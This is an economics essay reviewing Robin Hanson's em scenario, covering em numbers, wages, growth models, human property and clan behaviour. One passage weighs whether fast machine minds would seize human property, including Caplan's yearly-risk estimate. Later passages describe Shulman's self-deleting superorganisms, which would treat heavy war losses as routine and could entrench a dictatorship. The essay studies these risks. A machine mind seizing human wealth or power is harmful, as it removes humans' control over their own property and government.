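$$N = \frac{S}{8{,}760\,c} .$$

People now earn very roughly $60 trillion a year from work, a little over half of the world's output. If employers spent all of it on ems that cost $1 an hour, they could run about 6.8 billion. Ems would outnumber the world's 8.2 billion humans once the cost fell just below 84 cents an hour.

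Ems could take most jobs well before that. If about 3.6 billion people work 2,000 hours a year, $60 trillion comes to about $8.30 an hour. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience, so an employer would pay for two hours of running time per hour of work. Ems would therefore undercut the average human worker once they cost less than about $4.15 an hour to run. At that price, $60 trillion would support only about 1.65 billion of them. Ems could do most of the world's work and still be a minority of the population while their running cost was between roughly $4 and 84 cents an hour.

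The formula also assumes that ems run at human speed. Hanson expects an em's running cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, and thinks a typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human. The same money would then pay for a thousandth as many ems, though they would do as much thinking in total. On a budget of $60 trillion, ems that fast would outnumber humans only if the amount of thinking a human does in an hour cost less than a tenth of a cent. Whether ems would be most of the population therefore depends partly on whether one counts minds or hours of experience.

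The least reliable number in the formula is $S$, because cheap labour would change how much labour employers buy. If they wanted only as much work as humans do now, they would spend less than they do today. But they might find many new uses for workers at $2 an hour and end up spending more.

A standard production function gives some idea of how much more. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses one called Cobb-Douglas to explain how wages might fall:

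$$Y = A\,L^a K^b ,$$

where $Y$ is output, $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour and $K$ is capital, such as buildings and machines. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is $aY/L$. Employers then spend $aY$ on labour in total, a fixed share of output. Suppose $a$ is one half, close to labour's share today, and capital stays the same. If the wage halves, employers hire four times as much labour and spend twice as much on it.

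For ems that cost $1 an hour to run and work half the time, the results differ widely:

| What employers do | Yearly spending on ems | Number of ems |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the same hours of work as today | $14 trillion | 1.6 billion |
| Spend the same amount as today | $60 trillion | 6.8 billion |
| Follow the Cobb-Douglas rule | $250 trillion | 29 billion |

None of these is a forecast. The third assumes that new workers would be useful even without new buildings or machines, and that a rush for computers would not raise the price of hardware. Over a longer period, ems would build more capital, which would support more ems, until land and energy limited further growth.

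Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Econlib, asked what all these ems would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Ems would therefore earn most of $S$ by making and maintaining the things that keep ems running, and would not have to earn it from human customers.

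### What biological humans would live on

Few humans could support themselves on $2 an hour, at least in rich countries, and in Hanson's model wages may fall below human subsistence. The one exception he allows is that people might pay extra for a human waiter or nurse, perhaps because being served by a human carries status. If they kept spending a constant share of their income on such services, human wages could rise along with the economy.

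Everyone else would need income from capital. Humans would own nearly everything at the start, including the companies that make computers and those that lend money to ems. As the em economy grew, these assets would become more valuable. Hanson expects humans' share of the world's wealth to fall while their total wealth rises quickly. He compares them to retirees, who earn no wages but live comfortably on their investments.

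Caplan agrees with him about this, and in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* he summarises their view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that growing populations make people richer. Humans would keep getting richer because they owned land, capital and robots, while the robots would have only their wages.

But a rise in total human wealth would not help a person who owns nothing, and Hanson says that most people own little besides their ability to work. Consider someone who earns $30,000 a year and has $10,000 in an index fund. To replace the salary at a 5% return, they would need $600,000, so the fund would have to grow 60-fold. It might grow that much if the economy doubled six times, but the person would have to survive until then.

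In 1994, Hanson suggested that people prepare by buying a wide range of assets and selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares. On Econlib in 2009, Caplan gave similar advice to parents who worried that population growth would lower their children's wages. He recommended having fewer children and putting the savings in a trust that held land and capital, which gain value as population rises. Governments could also tax ems and pay the humans who lost out. Hanson prefers this to a ban, though he points out that it would take money from poor ems and give it to relatively rich humans.

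### Insuring against the loss of wages

Hanson has since worked out a more specific plan in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias. He wrote it with AI in mind, but it covers any machine that takes most jobs. The plan needs a precise trigger, such as labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, by a set date.

A fund then takes a broad mix of the world's stocks, bonds and property and splits each share into two certificates. If the trigger occurs by the date, the first certificate becomes the full share. Otherwise, the second does. Exactly one will pay out, so their prices should add up to the price of the share. If a share costs $100 and investors think the trigger has about a 5% chance, the first certificate should cost around $5. Workers buy the first, and less worried investors buy the second. The fund already holds the assets,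 so no insurer can go bankrupt when the claims arrive. The prices would also show how likely investors thought mass unemployment was.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. But that would cover only one year's wage, and a worker who lost their job for good would need many years' worth. The certificates would be a better deal than this suggests if the assets behind them soared in value once machines did the work, as Hanson expects. They would still pay nothing if jobs disappeared over 15 years, because the trigger would not be met.

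The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insurance would not protect anyone from a society damaged by mass unemployment. Hanson replied that there would be less damage if more people had insurance. He also warns against relying on local taxes, because the wealth might end up in another region. He says that he knows many people who worry about AI but none who has taken up the plan, and that regulations may prevent anyone from selling such certificates to workers.

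### Would ems respect human property?

All of this assumes that ems would keep honouring human ownership when humans were few, slow and no longer needed for work. Hanson argues that people rarely rob a group they are closely tied to. Short people could join together and kill all the tall people, but they have tall friends, and they know another group might be next. Ems who relied on the same banks and courts as humans would put their own savings at risk if they seized human wealth, and retired ems would be just as exposed as humans.

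Caplan objects on Econlib that fast ems would experience a very long time in which they could change their minds. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40% per calendar year. This assumes about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human, a year would contain only about 40 generations of 25 years, and the risk would be about 18%. That would still be alarming, but Caplan chose the 0.5% for illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

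Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". He thinks the em era might last a year or two of calendar time, and says he can offer little assurance about what would follow.

The hope also fits badly with the rest of his scenario. In 1994 he wrote that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and he advised governments to let ems live and work among ordinary people. In the book, humans live far from the em cities, and the ems who run those cities think roughly a thousand times faster than humans do. Few ems would have human friends, though shared banks and courts might still protect human wealth.

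### Caplan's docile tools

Caplan thinks that humans would choose obedient people to copy and then treat the copies as slaves. He reasons that most people, and so most legal systems, would not see ems as human. The humans in charge would decide which brains to copy and under what conditions, guided only by self-interest. They could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out how hard an em could work, then demand the same from every other copy and punish any that fell short. Caplan does not expect a revolt, because owners would have picked the most docile people to copy. On Econlib (2016), he predicts that people would treat ems much as they treat characters in video games.

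He also thinks this would be a good outcome, because humans would be rich and safe and he doubts that ems would be conscious. If he is wrong about consciousness, the outcome would be horrific.

Hanson replies in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, that slavery suits only some kinds of work. Threats of pain can get more out of people who row galleys or pick cotton, because an overseer can easily check their work. Threats work badly in jobs that need judgement or initiative, where a resentful worker can do a lot of damage, and he expects most em jobs to be like this. He also thinks an investor could recover the cost of a copy through ordinary debt. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and still built a bomb.

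As further evidence, Hanson says that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some statements in this review of the history are wrong. The figure for the South is too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in 1860. The historical share is also weak evidence about ems. Slaveholders had to capture or raise each slave, but Hanson concedes that copies of a single enslaved em could fill every slave job in the economy.

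In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that scanning would kill the person, so the first ems would have to be murder victims or volunteers who expected decent treatment. The need for volunteers would protect the first ems better than later ones, because attitudes could change after the volunteers were scanned.

His other argument is that slavery would hardly be profitable, because an owner can't take much from a worker whose wage barely covers its running costs. That would be convincing if wages fell to subsistence, but Hanson estimates that they could settle at up to four times the hardware cost. An em that cost $1 an hour to run and earned $4 would make its owner $3 an hour, or over $26,000 a year if it never stopped working.

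Owners might also edit ems to make them obedient. Tom West, a commenter on Caplan's review, suggested removing their self-awareness and keeping their intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that engineers could remove to do this without breaking the rest. West answered that researchers who could emulate a whole brain would surely understand it far better than anyone does now. Hanson's scenario depends on researchers not understanding the brain much better than they do now, at least for a while.

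Caplan's objection is mainly about how ems would live, and it does little to weaken the argument about how many there would be. An owner who kept all of an em's earnings would have as much reason to make another copy as an em who kept her own earnings.

### Could anyone restrict the supply?

All the ems copied from one person form a clan, which might limit its own numbers to keep its wages up. In 1994, Hanson expected that because training the first copy is expensive, some clans would control copying centrally and charge more than the running cost, much as software companies do.

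A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that such an agreement would quickly collapse. An em facing deletion would gladly work for a cent less than the clan's price, and one defector could make as many copies as employers wanted. Hanson answered that a clan would pay for its members' training and marketing in return for a contractual share of their wages, so no member could agree to work for less. A clan without such contracts would never recover its costs and go bankrupt.

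This explains why wages might stay somewhat above the cost of hardware, but not why they would stay far above it. A contract binds only one clan's members, so a rival clan that is nearly as good at the job can undercut any price that more than covers its own training costs. A clan could keep a large margin only if it were much better than every rival, or if the clans formed a cartel.

Governments could restrict supply more effectively. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists ways humanity might avoid subsistence incomes. One is a world government that controls population, and another is defences strong enough for a single country to limit its own numbers safely. Hanson replied that strong defences might keep incomes high in the countries that chose limits, but would not keep the world's median income high, because most ems would soon live in countries without limits.

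### Poor in comfort

An em on a subsistence wage would not go hungry or get ill. Its food, furniture and scenery would all be virtual, and Hanson expects virtual worlds to be spectacularly comfortable and beautiful. Bayesian Investor considers most of the book's ems too comfortable to count as poor. Hanson points out that nearly all humans lived at subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replies that this would hardly console a middle-class parent whose child was going to live that way.

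These ems would lack free time. An idle hour uses as much hardware and energy as an hour of work, so an em whose wage only just covered its costs could afford just enough rest to stay productive. Even a small margin would help a lot. An em that earned twice its running costs over a full day of work and rest could work half as much and still cover them.

An em could also run more slowly. Alexander works out the cheapest possible retirement for an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved only $10. At a thousandth of that speed, it would cost 10 cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1% interest. The em could live on its savings indefinitely, but it would experience only about one week every 20 years, and it would depend on nothing happening to its computer in the meantime.

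## How fast an em economy could grow

At about 3% growth a year, the world economy's output doubles roughly every 23 years. For an economy with copyable workers, Hanson's estimates of the doubling time range from little more than a week to 18 months. The shortest come from the history of growth and the longer ones from economic theory, which is a much better guide.

### Why copyable workers change growth

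A country can use its output to build more machines but not more people, so each new machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less output than the one before. In a Cobb-Douglas production function where labour and capital each have a share of one half, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 41%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), rich countries have made up for the shortage of workers by raising each worker's productivity by about 2% a year.

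If factories could make workers too, this limit would disappear. Let $K$ be the total value of an economy's machines and minds. Each dollar of $K$ produces $B$ dollars of output a year, people save and invest a share $s$ of that output, and a share $d$ of $K$ wears out. Then $K$ grows by $sBK - dK$ a year, so its growth rate, and that of output, is

$$g = sB - d .$$

Suppose people invest half of output, $B$ is 2.4, and a fifth of the capital wears out each year. Then $g = 0.5 \times 2.4 - 0.2 = 1$, and output doubles every $\ln 2 / 1 = 0.69$ years, or about eight months.

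Nobody knows the right values, and the answer is very sensitive to them:

| Share invested, $s$ | Output per unit of capital, $B$ | Wear, $d$ | Growth, $g$ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 21 months |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.5 years |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 23 years |

The last row uses the present-day values from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). If machines and minds together produced no more per dollar than capital does now, the economy would grow no faster than it does now. So for fast growth, workers have to be cheap compared with what they produce, as well as copyable. A $10,000 computer running an em whose work was worth $24,000 a year would have a $B$ of 2.4, but the em would also need power stations, factories and buildings, which take much longer to earn back their cost.

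A high $B$ would also make ems more expensive to run, because investors would expect the same return from an em's computer as from any other investment. In the first row, that return is 220% a year after wear, so the $10,000 computer would have to earn $24,000 a year, or $2.74 for every hour it ran. At 5% interest, it would need to earn only 29 cents an hour.

It's also unclear who would save half of output. Ems on subsistence wages could save almost nothing, so nearly all of it would have to come from the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly off capital save more than wage earners today. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) works out when saving from the income generated by machines and artificial workers could alone pay for further automation. Before that point, automation depends partly on human workers'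 savings, and it can undermine itself by cutting their wages too early.

### The argument from history

Hanson's estimates of a week or two come from fitting curves to the past. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, used 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. Most of these are really estimates of population, converted to output on the assumption that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He found that three eras of steady growth fit the series well:

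| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. It would reach the 6.3-year doubling time once the slow transition from farming to industry was complete.

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next era brought a similar jump, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thinks machine workers are a likely cause, because most inventions improve only one small part of the economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he points out that manufacturing made up less than 10% of US output, whereas wages accounted for about two thirds of income in rich countries, so cheap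 machine workers would affect nearly every part of the economy.

This inference rests on two transitions. Hanson adds a third, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, but brain size is not economic output. He also fitted the same data with a sum of four exponentials, and the average error was almost the same (1.8% against 1.7%). Under that fit, the next doubling time could be anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years.

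The magazine article gives another range, a week to a month, but its own figures don't produce it. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by speed-ups of 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. Getting close to Hanson's range requires starting from 6.3 years, a number that later growth hasn't supported. On his fitted curve, growth in 2020 would have been midway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year, but in the years around the pandemic it was nearer 3%.

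The past may not divide into distinct eras of growth. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, a post on the blog *Cold Takes*, points out that continuous acceleration could also explain why modern growth is so much faster. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complains that hardly anyone in this debate, including Hanson, systematically measures how well the curves fit such noisy data. Models of smooth acceleration can also produce impossible forecasts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

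In the abstract of the final version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. Two past jumps show that growth can speed up a hundredfold, but they are far too few to predict the size of another. A two-week doubling time would also be extreme. In the growth model, it needs a $g$ of about 18, so if people invested half of output, $B$ would have to be about 36. Computers, buildings and power stations would, on average, have to produce their own value in ten days.

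### Hanson's model of machine workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson reaches a much less dramatic result by adding machine workers to a standard growth model. Steady growth in this model is

$$g = \frac{a + \alpha h + \gamma p}{1 - \beta - \gamma} .$$

Here $a$ is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), $h$ is the growth rate of the human population (1.5%) and $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall (35%, which halves them every two years). The contribution of each input to output is $\alpha = 0.25$ for human labour, $\gamma = 0.02$ for computers and $\beta = 0.5$ for all other capital.

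With these values, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. If machines then take over all human work, labour's share of 0.25 moves to computers, so $\alpha$ falls to zero and $\gamma$ rises to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If humans keep jobs worth a share of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

Almost all of this speed-up comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stays constant ($p = 0$), machine workers raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3% a year. Chips no longer improve as fast as they did when Hanson wrote. In *Discussion*, a response to another economist's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) show that the price of a given level of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. At 8%, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 14% a year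 and a doubling time of five years. That is probably too pessimistic, since the parallel chips that run AI kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits.

Hanson meant his estimate to be conservative. He assumed strong diminishing returns, and he did not let technology improve any faster as the economy grew. When he did let it improve with experience, lowering labour's contribution only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.241, cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth kept accelerating. But his model also assumes that new capital is ready to use at once and never wears out, which makes the estimate too high.

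### Why wages could rise before they fall

The same paper explains how machines could raise wages for centuries and then lower them. Jobs complement one another, so when a machine does one job well, the others become more valuable. In the 1920s, machines made cars cheap to produce, which raised the pay of car designers and machinists. But a machine also replaces whoever did its job before, as when saddle makers lost work because of cars.

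While computers do only a few jobs, most people work in jobs that benefit from them, and wages rise with output. As computers get cheaper, they take over one kind of job after another. Once they can do nearly every job, people have few others to move into, and wages start to fall about as fast as computer prices.

Machines could take over most jobs quickly. Hanson takes a case where people's advantage over computers is three times greater in a job at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22% a year, machines would go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. Ems might take over jobs even faster, because an em would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person. Rising wages before ems became cheap would therefore not be evidence that wages would keep rising.

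Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that computers can do any work if they have enough computing power, which would also be true of ems with suitable bodies. A person's wage then can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace them, but total wages end up higher than before automation. To prove this, he imagines a group of workers who withdraw into a zone without AI and keep producing what they did before. If they would earn more there, the economy outside could not have been using them efficiently.

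The proof fails if the workers also need land or energy, because the machine economy would bid up their prices. Restrepo accepts this, though he expects machines to expand the supply of energy and usable land. The exception would matter in an economy that doubled every year or two.

### Land, energy and time

In the simple model, output grows exactly in proportion to capital. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls this a "knife edge", because even slightly diminishing returns must eventually bring growth down. That is correct, but growth can stay fast while capital multiplies many times over. Natural resources earn less than 5% of world income. If the fixed supply of land and resources earned 5% of income, output would grow with $K^{0.95}$, and the first economy in the table would still be growing by 62% a year after its capital had multiplied a thousandfold.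 If the share were 23%, as Hanson's numbers imply, growth would have fallen below 5% a year by that point.

After that, growth would depend on technology. Trammell and Korinek show that the growth rate settles at the rate of technological improvement divided by the share of the inputs that can't accumulate. If technology improves by 1% a year and only land is fixed, with a share of 5%, the economy grows by 20% a year. Today, with labour fixed as well, the same formula gives about 1.5%.

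Energy sets a firmer limit. People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, so energy use could double a little over 12 times before it matched that supply. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy that doubled every eight months would need all of that sunlight within about nine years, and one that doubled every two weeks would need it within six months. Better efficiency would delay this somewhat. Metals are less of a problem, because even the "rare earths" used in electronics are common at low concentrations, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them.

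Construction takes time too, however fast the ems think. If new capital takes $T$ years to build and start working, the growth equation becomes

$$g = sB\,e^{-gT} - d .$$

With a delay of one year, the doubling time in the first example rises from eight months to 16. A two-week doubling time would then not be feasible, because $sB$ would have to be over a billion. Fast ems could shorten the design work and the paperwork, but not the time concrete takes to set.

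The supply of computers could also limit growth. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. At those rates, all the world's computers could run between 1,000 and 100,000 brains at human speed. Running eight billion would take 16 to 23 more doublings of capacity. An emulation may also need more computing than the brain's own activity suggests.

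### Work that resists automation

Jones and Tonetti make the strongest case for slow growth. They treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so output depends mostly on the least productive ones. If machines became infinitely productive at all the mental work that could be done from a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by only about 18%. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise less than fourfold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

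In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

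Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much faster result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by focusing on research. Better technology speeds up further research, and higher output pays for more of it. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough. No real economy can reach infinite output, so these dates are best read as the point where the models stop working.

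Ems could in principle remove all the weak links at once. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and calming a patient with dementia. A good enough em would already know how to do these things if the original person did. But until it had a capable body, it could do only mental work, and automating all of that adds 18%. So an em economy would depend on robotics almost as much as on neuroscience.

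### The same growth from AI

These models don't require the machine workers to be copies of people. The equation $g = sB - d$ applies whether the minds in $K$ are scanned from brains or trained as AI. Hanson's own growth paper covers both, and Restrepo's results require only computers that can do the work. Evidence that machine labour would speed up growth therefore doesn't support the claim that ems will provide that labour.

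AI may even have an advantage over ems. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. AI developers can replace any algorithm with one that does the same work and needs less computing. Em makers have less freedom because they have to preserve whatever makes an em behave like the original person.

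## Which minds would be copied, and what their society would be like

An employer who could copy any worker would have no reason to copy an average one. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that most ems would come from the few hundred most productive humans. In *The Age of Em*, he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of copies of one person. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those alive today, so ems would be a very unusual sample of humanity.

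Hanson compares the people whose minds would be copied to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects them to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, married, religious morning people, because people with these traits tend to be more productive.

After such extreme selection, ems would differ noticeably from typical humans even in traits only weakly linked to productivity. Suppose a trait and productivity both follow bell curves, with a correlation of only 0.2. The 1,000 most productive of 8.2 billion people would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, and so about $0.2 \times 5.3 \approx 1.1$ standard deviations above the mean in the trait. The typical em would then have more of the trait than about 86% of humans. This estimate is rough, since a correlation among ordinary workers may not hold among the very best.

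Attitudes to copying would matter as much as talent. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander explains that some people would see deleting one of their thousand copies as little more than letting another version of themselves take over. They would volunteer for short jobs that end in deletion, and would outcompete everyone else.

### How a 5% advantage takes over

Suppose one clan gets 5% more work than its rivals out of the same hardware, and all clans spend their earnings on making more copies. If $p_0$ is the clan's share of ems at the start and $p_n$ its share after $n$ rounds of copying, then

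$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 1.05^{\,n}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} .$$

A clan that begins as one em in a thousand grows like this:

| Rounds of copying | Clan's share of all ems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 142 | 51% |
| 200 | 95% |
| 236 | 99% |

How long this takes depends on the length of a round. If clans made new copies only when the economy doubled, and it doubled every month, the clan would need 12 years to reach a majority, which is longer than Hanson expects the whole em era to last. But if employers chose again each working day which ems to run, a round would take 86 seconds at 1,000 times human speed, and the clan would reach a majority in under three and a half hours.

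An auction for hardware could displace less productive ems just as quickly. Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that when wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage lets one group of ems outbid the rest. If an hour of computing costs $1 and an ordinary em's work is worth $1, an em whose work is worth $1.05 can pay slightly more. Once the rent passes $1, the ordinary ems' wages no longer cover it.

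In practice the advantage would have to last, and rivals might copy whatever training produced it. The best lawyer is also unlikely to be the best plumber. Hanson therefore expects many clans, each strong in its own line of work, and expects employers to build teams from people who think differently. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes a future with billions or even trillions of ems in each clan. That would take a far bigger economy than today's. At $1 an hour, current world wages could support 6.8 billion ems, or 6.8 million in each of 1,000 clans.

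### Forecasts that follow from costs

Much of *The Age of Em* works out what people would do if thinking had a price per hour. These forecasts need few assumptions about what ems would be like as people, but they depend heavily on numbers nobody knows.

Hanson bases his estimate of the typical em's speed, about 1,000 times human speed, on the length of careers. If the economy doubles every month, jobs change so fast that a slow em's skills go out of date before it can make full use of them. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences about 83 years per doubling, close to the century or so for which Hanson thinks a mind stays competitive. But his growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, and the same reasoning would then put the typical speed at only about 55 times human speed.

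Speed in turn determines how close together ems have to live. Two ems can talk naturally in virtual reality only if signals travel between them and back within their reaction time. For a human reaction time $t$ of a tenth of a second, a speed-up of $s$ and signals at the speed of light $c$, the greatest distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2s} = \frac{300{,}000 \times 0.1}{2 \times 1{,}000} = 15 \text{ km} .$$

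Hanson gives the same figure. He expects most ems to crowd into a few very dense cities, with the faster ones mostly near the centre. Hardware packed that closely would overheat, so he sets aside about half of each city's volume for cooling pipes, which might bring in slurries of ice and carry out nearly boiling water. Travel between cities would be rare. Alexander points out that a one-hour flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like forty days. At 55 times human speed, though, ems could meet comfortably from about 270 kilometres apart and would have much less reason to live so close together.

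Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. An employer copies a rested em at the start of its working day, gives the copy a task that might last an hour, and ends or retires it afterwards. A spur needs barely more than an hour of running time for each hour of work, while an ordinary em needs two. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. Whatever the spur learned disappears with it, so spurs suit work that teaches the worker little of lasting use.

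Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital copies her rested mind for each shift, and she never needs another night's sleep. An em could also take a holiday every day while a thousand copies, made each morning, did the work, so every copy would remember a life of almost constant holidays.

Spurs could also keep secrets. Suppose an em wants to persuade a colleague that confidential information it holds supports a decision. Each sends a copy into a sealed computer, where the em's copy shows the colleague's copy all the information. The computer outputs only a yes or no, and both copies end. Police could search private files in the same way and learn only whether someone had broken the law.

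Ems would need to retire only if their minds grew rigid with experience. Hanson infers that they would from the way brains and other complex systems age, but no human brain has lived long enough to test this over two or three centuries. Retired ems could run more slowly to save money. Alexander describes a stranger option, in which thousands of copies pool their savings and all but one, chosen at random, cease to exist.

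### Forecasts that follow from comparisons with people

Hanson expects ems to trust their own clans more than people trust their families or identical twins. Clan members would borrow together, bargain over wages together, share legal liability and vote as a bloc. A clan could also advise its members using the experience of others in nearly the same position. Alexander gives the example of an em who, before asking another em on a date, looks up how often the other em's copies have agreed to go out with its own copies.

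Clans would have an economic reason for some of this, because lenders and employers would judge an em by how its copies had behaved. The trust between copies is extrapolated from identical twins, who share genes but not memories. Nobody knows how people would get on with someone who remembered the same childhood and wanted the same job. Hanson expects clans to keep members from arguing or competing with one another, and warns that clan favouritism would be a bigger problem than nepotism is now.

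His forecast of a 12-hour working day has better historical support. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that between about 1820 and 1850 men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week, or about 12 hours a day, six days a week. So ems could work much longer hours than people do now without exceeding what ordinary people have done, and low wages would push them to.

Hanson's forecast about values is less reliable. He thinks that farming societies needed strong social pressure to make people work hard, obey and conform, and that people drifted back towards the habits of their foraging ancestors as industry made them rich. He expects poor ems to reverse this drift and care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about leisure, travel, variety and sharing. But he expects attitudes to sex to stay relaxed.

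Caplan objects on Econlib that income and conservatism are almost unrelated. In his view, richer people and societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson answers that he meant a particular cluster of values and had cited research on how those values vary with national wealth.

Even if that research is right, it may not apply to ems. Farmers feared hunger, disease and raids, while an em on a low wage would live in comfort. If farmers' values come from danger and not from low income alone, ems might never acquire them. Ems would also start with the values of the people scanned, many of whom would be among the richest and most successful people in a rich society.

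### Copies that act as one organism

Shulman argues that competition would favour groups much more closely knit than Hanson's clans. He calls such a group a superorganism, meaning a set of related ems who are each ready to accept deletion for the group's shared aims. He compared these groups to social insects when he presented the idea in an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

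A superorganism's first advantage would be productivity. People's performance varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save an em at its best, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy before its performance fell. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times. The superorganism could also test teaching methods or software changes on millions of copies, keep the best copies and delete the rest. Ems who wanted to survive would resist both practices.

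He doesn't think such people would be hard to find. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might expect to die but accept it, as soldiers do for their country. Someone who cared only about her own future copies would also want them to care about one another, because that would serve all of them best.

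Copies with the same values could trust one another without courts. Tests on one copy would show how the others were likely to behave, and deleting each copy after a short time would stop its values from drifting. Shulman sees large consequences for power:

- **Business.** A company that develops a better worker has to stop others from copying it illegally. A superorganism could trust its own members not to make extra copies, so it would depend less on patents.
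- **War.** Suppose a country could destroy its rival by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in return. Ordinary people would see this as a catastrophe. A superorganism might see it as routine deletion, because it could replace the dead as soon as it had the hardware. Recovering from a 90% loss takes only 3.3 doublings.
- **Government.** A ruler could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies of one loyal person, with an officer for every resident if necessary. The same force could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

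Rival superorganisms could also send joint teams to inspect each other's territory, then delete what the inspectors learned unless they found a violation. That would make treaties much easier to enforce. Shulman thinks easier enforcement could lead to a single world authority, which might prevent the worst effects of competition or impose terrible values on everyone.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies doing different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A superorganism that keeps returning to a single saved copy would lose much of this learning and innovate less. He also doubts that people could become much more loyal without losing some mental agility, since evolution has already shaped human minds for loyal teamwork. In nature and in business, values align much more closely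 within small units than across large ones.

He thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the same gains. Even an em that didn't love the group could agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay its costs.

Hanson's answer is persuasive for ordinary work, because a spur needs only to accept a short life. It is weaker for war and government, where no court has authority over the parties. Hanson partly concedes this in *The Age of Em*, where he expects strong central rulers to become more feasible when they can put their own copies in positions of trust.

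### What competition could remove

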